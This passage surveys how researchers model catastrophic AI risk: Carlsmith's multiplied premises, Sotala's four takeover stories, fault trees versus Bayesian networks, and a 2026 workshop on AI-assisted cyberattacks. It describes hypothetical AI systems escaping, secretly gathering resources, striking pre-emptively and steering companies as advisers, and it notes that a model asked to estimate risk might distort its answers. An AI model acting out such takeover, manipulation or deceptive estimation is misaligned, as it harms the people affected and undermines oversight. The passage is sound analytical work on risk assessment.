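The page's example of a conjunctive model is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 multiplied the probabilities of six premises about power-seeking AI. He estimated each probability assuming the earlier premises were true, which in principle deals with the problem, and arrived at a risk of existential catastrophe of about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent.

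### Other routes to catastrophe

A more basic objection is that the six conditions are necessary only for the route that Barrett and Baum chose. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) described many other routes, any one of which could end in disaster. He thought that concentrating on the usual story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, made people more likely to overlook the alternatives. It also exposed them to the fair criticism that such a specific story depends on many details all being true.

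Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if it had enough of a "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. The level required depends on the world's defences, and anyone who commands a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. This also answers critics who call superintelligence a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI would need to be good only at the dangerous ones.

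An AI might also not need to escape, because its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, to commit a crime, on ethical grounds, out of desperation or because they trust it. An AI that officially only gives advice could still be in charge if its advice had always been right and no employee dared to ignore it. An AI might also attack before it is sure of winning if it expects that waiting would let a rival act first and leave it with an even smaller chance of success. Even if an early attack failed to conquer the world, it might kill ten million people, which is Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe.

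Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) combines these possibilities into four stories.

| Story | What happens |
|---|---|
| The classic takeover | A self-improving AI escapes, gathers resources in secret and strikes |
| The gradual takeover | Companies and governments hand over one function after another until they depend on AI |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Many fairly weak AIs attack early, each afraid that a stronger one will act first |
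| Is humanity feeling lucky? | A company follows its AI adviser until it dominates the world |

Only the classic takeover fits Barrett and Baum's tree well. In the gradual takeover, nobody tries to contain the AI, and the AI may never go through a takeoff. Barrett and Baum had said that other scenarios could also cause great harm, and that they chose the classic takeover because it had received so much attention. Their tree is therefore one branch under an OR gate in a larger tree.

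Suppose the classic route has a 25 per cent chance and three others have 10 per cent each. The chance that at least one happens is about 45 per cent if they are independent. It could be as low as 25 per cent if the others happen only when the classic route does, or as high as 55 per cent if no two ever happen together. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, noted that the routes are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gradually gained power could also find a way to make itself far more powerful. Adding up the routes' probabilities would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

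A list of routes can make the total risk look too high, whereas a chain of conditions can make it look too low. Someone who describes a single 10 per cent danger in five different ways, gives each version a probability of 5 per cent and treats them as independent will get a total of 23 per cent. Sotala avoids this error by giving no probabilities, so his chapter can't show how much the extra routes add. It does show that readers can't infer much about the total risk from a low probability for one route.

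Because there are several routes to catastrophe, a solution to one may leave the others open. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a perfect method for aligning AI with its developers' wishes would remove only one of the catastrophic risks. Someone could still misuse an obedient system, perhaps years after everyone thought the danger had passed.

Some routes to catastrophe may not suit a fault tree, because they have no single top event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment. But if institutions weaken a little every year until they can't cope with a shock, a fault tree for that shock could leave out most of the reasons the shock was fatal.

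### The workshop of 2026

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, computer security, risk modelling and governance discussed how to model AI risks better. They concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons built with the help of AI, and on some kinds of loss of control. They could not say which AI risks suit fault trees, event trees or some other kind of diagram. They also compared two recent proposals.

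Malcolm Murray and colleagues published a risk model for AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. It follows an attack step by step, starting from historical data on how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how much an AI with a given score on a hacking test would change each number. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each of an attempt's three steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The expected loss is $12.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60 per cent, the expected loss rises by nearly three-quarters, to $21.6 million, because the improvements at each step multiply.

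The other proposal, by Krystal Jackson and several co-authors, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. It can therefore represent something like the shared generator directly. However, it needs a lot of information, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent how attackers and defenders constantly react to one another.

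Most current models assume that their quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every link quickly becomes impractical because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. Some participants therefore doubted that complicated models are worth building from such poor data, since they may look more accurate without being so. Baum and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that more detail would be better, but they were starting from a formula with only three parts.

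The workshop participants also faced Sotala's problem. A model covers only the scenarios that somebody chose to include, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two precautions, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a system's risk is below some limit, because that requires an upper bound.

Better numbers are hard to get. Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons to give a meaningful estimate, and their time is expensive. Some researchers have asked language models to play the experts, and the answers have correlated well with human ones in some tests. But this relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, and a more capable model might have its own reasons to distort its answers. Baum and colleagues' method of inferring estimates from other people's books required even fewer resources,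 but nobody at the workshop seems to have proposed returning to it.

Researchers also can't check a finished model against the catastrophes it describes, because those catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead, for example by measuring how much more novice hackers achieve with unrestricted use of an AI model. They also expect the field to need several models side by side, as climate science does. Two models that disagree widely about the annual damage may still rank precautions in the same order, and that ranking is often all a decision requires. The participants did not settle how often to update such models, but they generally thought updates should follow new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI, and not just a fixed schedule.
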